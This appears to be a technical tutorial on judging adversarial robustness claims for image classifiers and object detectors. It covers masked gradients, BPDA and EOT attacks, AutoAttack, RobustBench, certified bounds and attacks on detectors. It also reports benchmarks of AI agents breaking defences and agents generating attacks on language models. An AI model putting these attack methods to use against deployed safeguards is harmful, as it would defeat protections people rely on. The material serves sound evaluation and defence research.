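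Random search is also useful when gradients exist but take too much computation. ABS, a defence for MNIST, runs 50 steps of gradient descent 1,000 times to classify a single digit. Its designers therefore tested it only with black-box attacks. With 12 changed pixels, Pointwise raised its error to 31% and Sparse-RS raised it to 55%.

Gradient attacks usually need fewer passes on ordinary networks, and σ-zero is better when the budget counts colour values or the aim is the smallest change. For testing claims about single-pixel changes in small images, the first stage of CornerSearch is hard to improve on. It tests every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image in 8,192 queries, but it can miss a change that works only with an intermediate colour.

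## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

With a pixel-count budget, random search can beat a gradient attack because gradient methods handle the shape of the allowed set poorly. Under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 this explanation is much less likely, and the cause is usually masked gradients, meaning that adversarial examples exist but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. A robust model and a model with masked gradients can have the same accuracy under PGD, so an evaluator needs other ways to tell them apart.

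### Three ways gradients mislead

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had been claimed, but not proven, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on designs that spoiled the model's gradients in one of three ways.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the model has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. An attacker can get around this by running the real model forwards but replacing the broken step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. Rounding hardly changes the image, so the stand-in can be a function that returns its input unchanged. If the network's slope at 0.5 is 3,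 the attack uses 3 instead of zero and keeps raising the pixel value until it passes 0.55 and rounds to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. If a defence resizes the image at random, each run gives a different gradient, and a step that suits one size may do nothing at the next. The attacker should average the gradient over many random draws before every step, a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT:

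g = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(tᵢ(x), y)

where each tᵢ is a fresh random transformation. The designers of one random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more random settings as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long loop before classification, for example to clean it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor per round, so a hundred factors of 0.8 scale it by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.2 scale it by about 80 million. The attacker can replace the loop with a stand-in on the backward pass. The attacker can also avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

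These are the accuracies that the attacks left on the seven defences:

| Defence | Main problem | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each value into a row of 0s and 1s) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (drops units at random) | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
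| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (the same idea with another generator) | vanishing | MNIST | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as complete breaks and Defense-GAN as a partial one. The two defences whose claimed robustness they could not reduce both used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding to this training made the network less robust, probably because it had trained against a weak attack. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%.

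### Warning signs

An evaluator can often spot masked gradients from the accuracy figures alone, because some combinations of figures are impossible if every attack works properly. Most of these signs come from Athalye and colleagues:

- FGSM beats PGD. The iterated attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its own paper, where transferred examples left 67% accuracy and the white-box attack left 80%.
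- Accuracy stays above zero however large ε is. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one of another class.
- Accuracy barely falls as ε grows, although the attacker has far more room.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Trying 100,000 random points within the budget should not beat a directed search.
- More steps or restarts keep lowering the accuracy. The search has not finished.

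The gradients may be unreliable even if none of these signs appear, because every attack in the evaluation may be failing for the same reason.

### Four figures that cannot all be right

Suppose a paper reports a new CIFAR-10 defence with 88% clean accuracy and the following invented results under ℓ∞:

| Attack | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 52% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 38% |
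| PGD, 40 steps | 0.5 | 24% |

The paper claims 61% robust accuracy based on PGD, the standard test. But the Square Attack fooled the model on enough images to show that its robust accuracy is at most 38%. If FGSM fooled it on any images that the Square Attack missed, the true figure is even lower.

The last row shows that the PGD attack itself is failing. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The model would then give every image the same class, so its accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set would be 10%. PGD leaves accuracy at 24%, so it is weaker than this simple attack.

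To find the cause, the evaluator computes the gradient twice for the same image. If both gradients were zero, the model would have a shattered or vanishing step. Here they are large but nearly at right angles to each other, which points to randomness, and the code does add noise to the image before classifying it. FGSM did better because PGD's 40 noisy steps partly cancel, leaving many pixels well inside the budget, while FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 8/255. The evaluator runs PGD again, averaging 50 gradients per step. Accuracy falls to 9% at 8/255 and to 0% at ε = 0.5, and the contradictions disappear. The defence's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 9%.

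### Checks that a program can run

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates this kind of diagnosis with six tests. The tests check the attack as it runs, so they require no second attack for comparison.

| Indicator | It fires when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the input gradient is zero or causes an error | a stand-in on the backward pass |
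| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | averaging the gradient |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last 10 steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a larger step size |
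| Transfer failure | the perturbation fools the stand-in model but not the real one | a loss or stand-in that covers the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | a different loss |

The evaluator checks for the first two problems on about ten images before the main run, since either would waste it. The evaluator checks for the next three after the run, and for the last one only if the attack is still failing for no visible reason. Pintor and colleagues found silent success even in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

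The tests were run on seven defences whose evaluations were already known to be wrong, using 100 images each. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. Defensive distillation, for example, fell from 95% to 1%. An adversarially trained model kept 48% accuracy under PGD and correctly set off none of the indicators.

Switching to Auto-PGD would not have been enough. On a defence that also rejects suspicious images, Auto-PGD left 3% robust accuracy with cross-entropy but 68% with the DLR loss, although DLR is usually the stronger choice. On a model protected by JPEG compression, it left 51% with cross-entropy and 70% with DLR, while the repaired attack left 1%.

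The unconstrained test needs more careful interpretation. It flagged attacks on all six of the more recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues examined, for two to ten of the ten images tested on each model. They called those evaluations unreliable but did not go on to find a lower accuracy for any of the six. The result is therefore a reason to try other losses, but it doesn't show that the published figures are wrong.

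### Fitting the attack to the defence

By 2020 most researchers knew they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, though nearly all had already been tested with some adaptive attack. Many of the defences' designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without checking whether it suited their own.

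One of the 13 shows why that fails. It detects adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and watching the logits. Carlini–Wagner examples lie so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes their label, while PGD examples have unusually high confidence, so the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gives the image the same logits as an ordinary image x_t of another class:

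minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖₂²

The resulting adversarial example is neither too close to the decision boundary nor classified with too much confidence. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% at ε = 8/255. The new attack lowered it to 17%, and to 0% when it also averaged over the noise. Averaging alone had not been enough in the original evaluation because PGD was still optimizing for high confidence.

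Breaking some of the other defences took far less ingenuity. An ensemble of deliberately diverse networks had a reported accuracy of 48% at ε = 0.01 against ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps lowered it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Three restarts brought it to 7%, and repeated runs of the Brendel–Bethge attack reduced it to 0%.

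A third defense masked gradients by design. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its loss jumps whenever the set of kept activations changes. With adversarial training, its reported accuracy was 50.0%. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image reduced its accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

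An adaptive attack can succeed without reducing accuracy to zero. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, had about 57% accuracy in its designers' adaptive test. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The underlying model was already moderately robust, with 42.5% accuracy, so the defence had added almost nothing.

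Nearly all these attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They used ordinary gradient descent against the part of the defence that mattered, with a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. No single method would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### A re-evaluation that needed correcting

The same thing happened a few years later. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a classifier that looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It seemed to reach high robustness without adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". The paper presents these recognisable changes as a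 side effect of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the defense's original evaluation. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found an adversarial example in only 60% of these tests, so it was too weak to support any claim about the real model's robustness.

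They traced much of the masking to CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers. For each class it returns the third-highest adjusted score across layers, so a tiny change to the image can switch which layer counts. Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the model that took a plain average of the layers, then transferred the perturbations to the real one. These are the accuracies at ε = 8/255 on 100 images, with each row adding to the one before:

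| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on the averaged copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures are corrected. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) pointed out a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so perturbations reached up to 160/255, twenty times the limit.

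Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under properly bounded attacks. The corrected results are consistent with that, since an ordinary network would score close to 0%, but 11% is far below 62%. They also show that recognisable perturbations are poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images to disk and check them with a separate script that uses no information about the attack. Every evaluator should do the same, because a bug that lets an attack exceed the perturbation budget makes it look stronger than it is.

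### Does reinforcement learning make models robust?

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network picks a class, sometimes at random, and receives a reward if it is right. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with a perturbation budget of 7, while the same network with ordinary training kept 5%.

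Their other results point to masked gradients. Perturbations made on the ordinary network and transferred to the reward-trained one cut its accuracy to 8.3%, so a black-box attack was far more effective than the white-box one. Accuracy under PGD also fell only from 71% to 56% as the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 7.

Comparing norms gives the clearest contradiction. The reward-trained network had 4.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within that bound has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48, so the network's true accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.2%. But the accuracy measured with ℓ2 PGD was 65.5%.

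Zou and colleagues ran gradient-free attacks, and they acknowledge that reward training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. Under Auto-PGD, the reward-trained network kept 16.7% and the ordinary one 15.4%. By the end of AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack, they kept 12.0% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues left attacks adapted to reward-trained models for future work.

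That gap matters most for their stronger claim, that reward training improves adversarial training. The combined model kept 32.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. The difference may be real, but longer training could explain some of it, because the reward-trained networks went through the training data 2,000 times and the others 100 times. Transferred perturbations also reduced the combined model's accuracy to 30.9%, while white-box ℓ2 PGD reduced it only to 48.6%. Until someone tests the combined model with an attack designed for it, 32.4% is best read as an upper bound.

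### Can AI agents do the re-evaluating?

Breaking a defence takes expert time, and researchers publish defences faster than experts can check them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents do this work. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the unperturbed images. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten in clean code as teaching exercises.

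Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real defences (the paper gives both six and nine as the count). Success on the exercises' tidy code was therefore a poor guide to success on real code.

The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and an iterated attack on 11, so most of the failures came before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. They also never found the right fix for masked gradients. One agent got past a non-differentiable step by writing a "gradient" that added up the pixel values.

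These are still the newest scores available, but the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could propose, run and refine attacks without human help produced new white-box attacks on language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents started from a library of working attacks and a ready-made scoring script, so they skipped the stages where most of the 2025 attempts failed. But their success makes it much less likely that adaptive attacks will always need a human expert.

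## Combining attacks and reporting the result

Designing an attack for a single defence takes time, so evaluators also need a standard test that works on most models without tuning. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
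3. FAB, also for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
4. The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. A robust image takes about 9,700 passes, while one that is easy to break may need fewer than 200.

The four attacks fail for different reasons. Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget, FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the Square Attack uses no gradients. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack at about 8/255. The strongest attack is different for each network.

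| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| A defence from 2019 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| A defence from 2020 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| A randomised defence from 2020 | 11.69% | 15.88% | 63.07% | 79.32% | 9.92% | 47.6% |

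FAB did not fool the third network on any image. It is also a poor choice against randomised models, because its adversarial images are so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make the model classify them correctly again. For the last row, Croce and Hein used the untargeted DLR loss and reused adversarial images they had made for a closely related version of the network.

The combined figure is lower than any single one because the attacks break different images. Suppose one attack breaks images 1, 2 and 3 out of five, and another breaks images 3 and 4. Robust accuracy is 40% under the first, 60% under the second and 20% under both together. The average of the two separate figures, 50%, does not measure the worst case. Even two strong attacks can each miss many images that the other breaks. In CIFAR-10 tests of few-pixel attacks, the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient,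 Accept with the Loss* broke 455 images that Sparse-AutoAttack missed, and Sparse-AutoAttack broke 263 that the new attack missed.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers with AutoAttack and measured a lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight, and the accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The remaining model's published figure came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of it.

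Plain PGD still overstates robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for robust ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The choice of attack also changed the ranking. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

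Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it can miss many adversarial examples. *RobustBench* reports that running the Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one on the third network in the table lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. On models without masked gradients, FAB and the Square Attack may add nothing. For example, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), they broke no image that Auto-PGD had missed.

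### RobustBench and the best current figures

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets. Its organisers normally run the test themselves. They accept only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation loop during classification. These rules keep out the designs that most often mask gradients, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard doesn't mean it failed. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists that figure too. The RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

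Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models in four of the leaderboard's categories with ordinary models. These were the most robust models in July 2026, with the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues for comparison:

| Model | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 99.50% |
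| Best in July 2026 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| Best in July 2026 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| Best in July 2026 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| Best in July 2026 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 31 points since 2017, but the best model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable, because its perturbation budget is half as large. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may miss more recent progress.

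The four best models all use MeanSparse, which makes a trained network's internal features sparser. An added step like this can disturb gradients, and Bunzel lists accuracy under AutoAttack, not the lowest accuracy found by any attack. An adaptive attack might therefore lower these figures.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Among those Bunzel could match to an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, accuracy was lower by a mean of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

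### From one budget to a curve

A leaderboard figure describes a model at a single ε. The robustness curve gives the accuracy at every ε:

ρ(ε) = share of test images whose minimum distance is greater than ε

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has a distance of zero. Suppose model A has the five distances from the earlier example (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3), and model B has distances of 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 on the same images. The curves pass through these points:

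| ε | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model B is 40 points ahead at ε = 0.5 and 40 points behind at 0.8, so the models' ranking depends on the ε used in the benchmark. The area under each curve equals the mean distance, which is 0.64 for model A and 0.54 for model B. The area is a fair summary if all budgets matter equally, but model B is still the better choice for someone who cares only about budgets near 0.5.

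### Scoring the attacks

The same curves can show how good an attack is. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran every attack on the same models and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. The curve for these smallest distances is the best available estimate of the worst case. An attack's optimality index measures how close it comes to that curve:

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

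Here ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve up to that point. Suppose the distances for model A above came from one attack, and all the attacks together reduced them to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. Then ε₀ is 1.0 and A* is 0.50. The attack's own area up to 1.0 is 0.58, so its optimality is (1.0 − 0.58)/(1.0 − 0.50), or 84%.

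Cinà and colleagues gave each attack at most 2,000 passes per image and averaged its score over five CIFAR-10 models or four ImageNet models. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that worked. The top scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for σ-zero under ℓ0, 93.2% for PDPGD under ℓ1, 92.9% for both DDN and Auto-PGD under ℓ2, and 97.6% for targeted Auto-PGD under ℓ∞. The basic iterative method from 2016 still scored 94.6% under ℓ∞, while FGSM scored 62.9%.

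Different implementations of the same attack sometimes scored very differently. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 26%. ART uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it reached the 2,000-pass limit before it could try the smaller budgets. Its low score comes partly from that limit and doesn't mean the attack is broken.

The original Auto-PGD code scored only 39.1% under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR loss. This difference may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10. Some libraries also had bugs, such as one that made Foolbox's version of FMN crash under ℓ0.

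The index compares attacks only with one another, so they can all score well even if masked gradients make them all fail on the same images.

### Choosing a combination under a limit on passes

Scionis and colleagues used the optimality index to build ensembles automatically. Their procedure starts with an empty ensemble. At each step, it considers every way of giving one attack more passes and picks the option that raises average optimality most per extra pass, until it reaches the limit. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, but only for a single ε.

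Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows the number of test models on which the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 passes | Whole curve, 12,000 passes | Standard ε, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

Comparing whole curves somewhat favours the ensembles, because AutoAttack tests only one ε at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, so AutoAttack looks weaker than it is wherever the true curve dips below a line. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, which most papers report, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. It is therefore still the better choice for a leaderboard figure under ℓ∞, while the ensembles are better for ℓ2 and for whole curves.

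The amount of computation also differs. AutoAttack used a mean of 192 passes per image on the most fragile of the 13 models under ℓ∞ and 6,691 on one of the most robust, and it has to run again for every new ε. An ensemble uses up to 12,000 passes but covers every ε at once. It contains only gradient attacks, so an evaluator should add the Square Attack in case the model masks its gradients.

Because rankings shift with ε, the defence that looks best at one budget may not look best when accuracy is compared across a range of ε. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and another had 58.9%. But when Scionis and colleagues scored the models by the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, the second was slightly ahead, by 60.4 to 59.5.

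Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save passes. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, since more passes can only lower its curve. This is sensible for screening, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because that model's curve is also only an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

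### What a sound report states

A claim such as "60% robust against PGD" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to check it. A sound report gives:

- **The allowed change.** This means the norm, ε, the pixel scale and any other limits. For example, Shirian and Vadaei limited both the average change and the change at each pixel, so "an ℓ1 budget" would not fully describe their test.
- **The model.** The report should identify the exact version of the weights and any processing of the image before classification, and give the clean accuracy.
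- **The attacks.** For each one, the reader needs the library and its version, the loss, the number of passes or queries, and the number of restarts. The AttackBench results show how much these details can matter.
- **The images.** The report should state how many images the evaluator used and how they were chosen.
- **The result.** The main figure should count an image as broken if any attack succeeded. Listing each attack's own figure beside it helps readers spot masked gradients.

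Small differences in robust accuracy are less reliable when fewer images are tested. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000. The two ImageNet models that swapped ranks under AutoAttack were only seven images apart in a sample of 1,000, so their order there is uncertain.

Overall robust accuracy can also hide classes on which the model is weak. RobustBench found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes on CIFAR-10, with a particularly large drop for deer under ℓ∞. Breaking the result down by class requires no further attacks.

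### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) objected that real attackers don't use small-norm attacks. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or write over it. Nobody will compare the result with the original, so they have no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

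RobustBench accepts much of this. It calls robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient" and warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. The case for testing it anyway is that small perturbations should not change the correct answer, and an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. A model with 44% accuracy at 8/255 can't do better than that against an attacker with the same access and more freedom.

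That argument is sound, but it concerns what an attacker could do. Real attackers may lack the model's weights or have an easier way to attack the system, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a deployed system will fail. Adversarial training could even make a service worse if its users never attack it, because it lowers clean accuracy, as Bunzel measured. That loss may be partly offset, since RobustBench found that more robust CIFAR-10 models also tended to be more accurate on images with ordinary corruptions.

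Small-norm tests work well for comparing defences and checking claims about them. A security assessment of a real product should start from what its attackers can do and want to achieve, and should also include cruder changes.

### Certified lower bounds

All these attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a certified method gives a lower bound. A simple certified method calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take when the pixels vary within the budget. If the lowest value in the margin's range is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

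These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a pixel value x can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, two units both copy it, and the margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The units cancel, so the margin is always 0.1 and the model is safe. But a method that tracks only ranges has to allow for the first unit being 0.4 while the second is 0.6, so it puts the lowest possible margin at −0.1 and can't certify the image. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

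Training a network for certification can make the bounds on its robust accuracy much tighter. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained this way at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, a range of 0.64 points. The network's designers had reported 96.38% from their own attack, above that range.

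Results this tight were not available for harder problems. In 2020, Croce and Hein wrote that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 at large budgets. RobustBench leaves certified bounds out of its rankings. Where a useful bound exists, it is worth reporting beside the attack result, because a small gap between the two rules out a much better attack. But a certificate applies only to its stated norm and budget, so the objection about real attackers still applies.

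## Moving from classifiers to object detectors

Robust accuracy is easy to define for a classifier, which gives one answer per image, either right or wrong. An object detector gives a list of detections, each with a rectangular box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. An attack can remove entries, change their classes, move their boxes or add entries for objects that aren't there. Most of the tests below use a public collection of photographs, either PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, or COCO, which has 80 classes and an average of 7.7 objects per image.

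### Many candidates for each object

Every detector starts with a backbone, a network that turns the pixels into features. Detectors differ in what they do next:

- Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box.
- One-stage detectors, such as YOLO and SSD, predict boxes and classes together. YOLOv3 lays grids of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells over the image and predicts three boxes per cell, which makes 10,647 candidates.
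- Transformer detectors, such as DETR, use a small set of learned queries. Training matches each real object to exactly one query, so the others learn to report nothing.

The first two kinds usually find the same object many times. To remove the duplicates, they measure how much two boxes overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100×100 boxes, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression then works through each class:

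1. Discard candidates with low confidence.
2. Keep the most confident box that remains.
3. Discard every other box whose IoU with it reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 until no boxes are left.

Suppose three overlapping candidates label the same animal "dog", with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The detector reports the first and suppresses the other two. If an attacker changes only the first label to "cat", that candidate no longer suppresses the second and the detector still reports a dog, so the attack has to affect all three.

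### Mean average precision

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object reaches a threshold. A second box on the same object counts as incorrect. The evaluator ranks all detections of a class by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

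Suppose a detector is tested on two real dogs and returns three detections: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.7. Ranked by confidence, precision is 1 at the first correct detection and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 83%. If an attack adds ten false dogs with confidence 0.95, average precision drops to 15%. If the ten false dogs have confidence 0.6, average precision stays at 83% because they rank below both correct detections. But an application that shows every box with confidence above 0.5 would then show eleven false detections instead of one.

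PASCAL VOC results normally use an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO's main score averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also rewards accurate boxes. mAP50 and mAP75 are the scores at the single thresholds 0.5 and 0.75.

### Attacking every candidate: Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated each candidate box as a small classification problem and attacked them all together. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, minimises

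Σₙ [z_y(n) − z_t(n)]

where z_y(n) is the logit of the correct class for box n, and z_t(n) is the logit of a wrong class that the attacker has assigned to it. Against Faster R-CNN, it runs as follows:

1. Collect the proposed boxes that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a confidence above 0.1.
2. Pick a random wrong class for each real class in the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the sum over the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly.
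4. Scale the gradient so that no pixel value changes by more than half a level out of 255, and take the step.
5. Return to stage 3 until every box is wrong or 150 iterations have passed.

Leaving out boxes that are already wrong saves computation and concentrates each step on the rest. If a box becomes correct again, the next iteration includes it.

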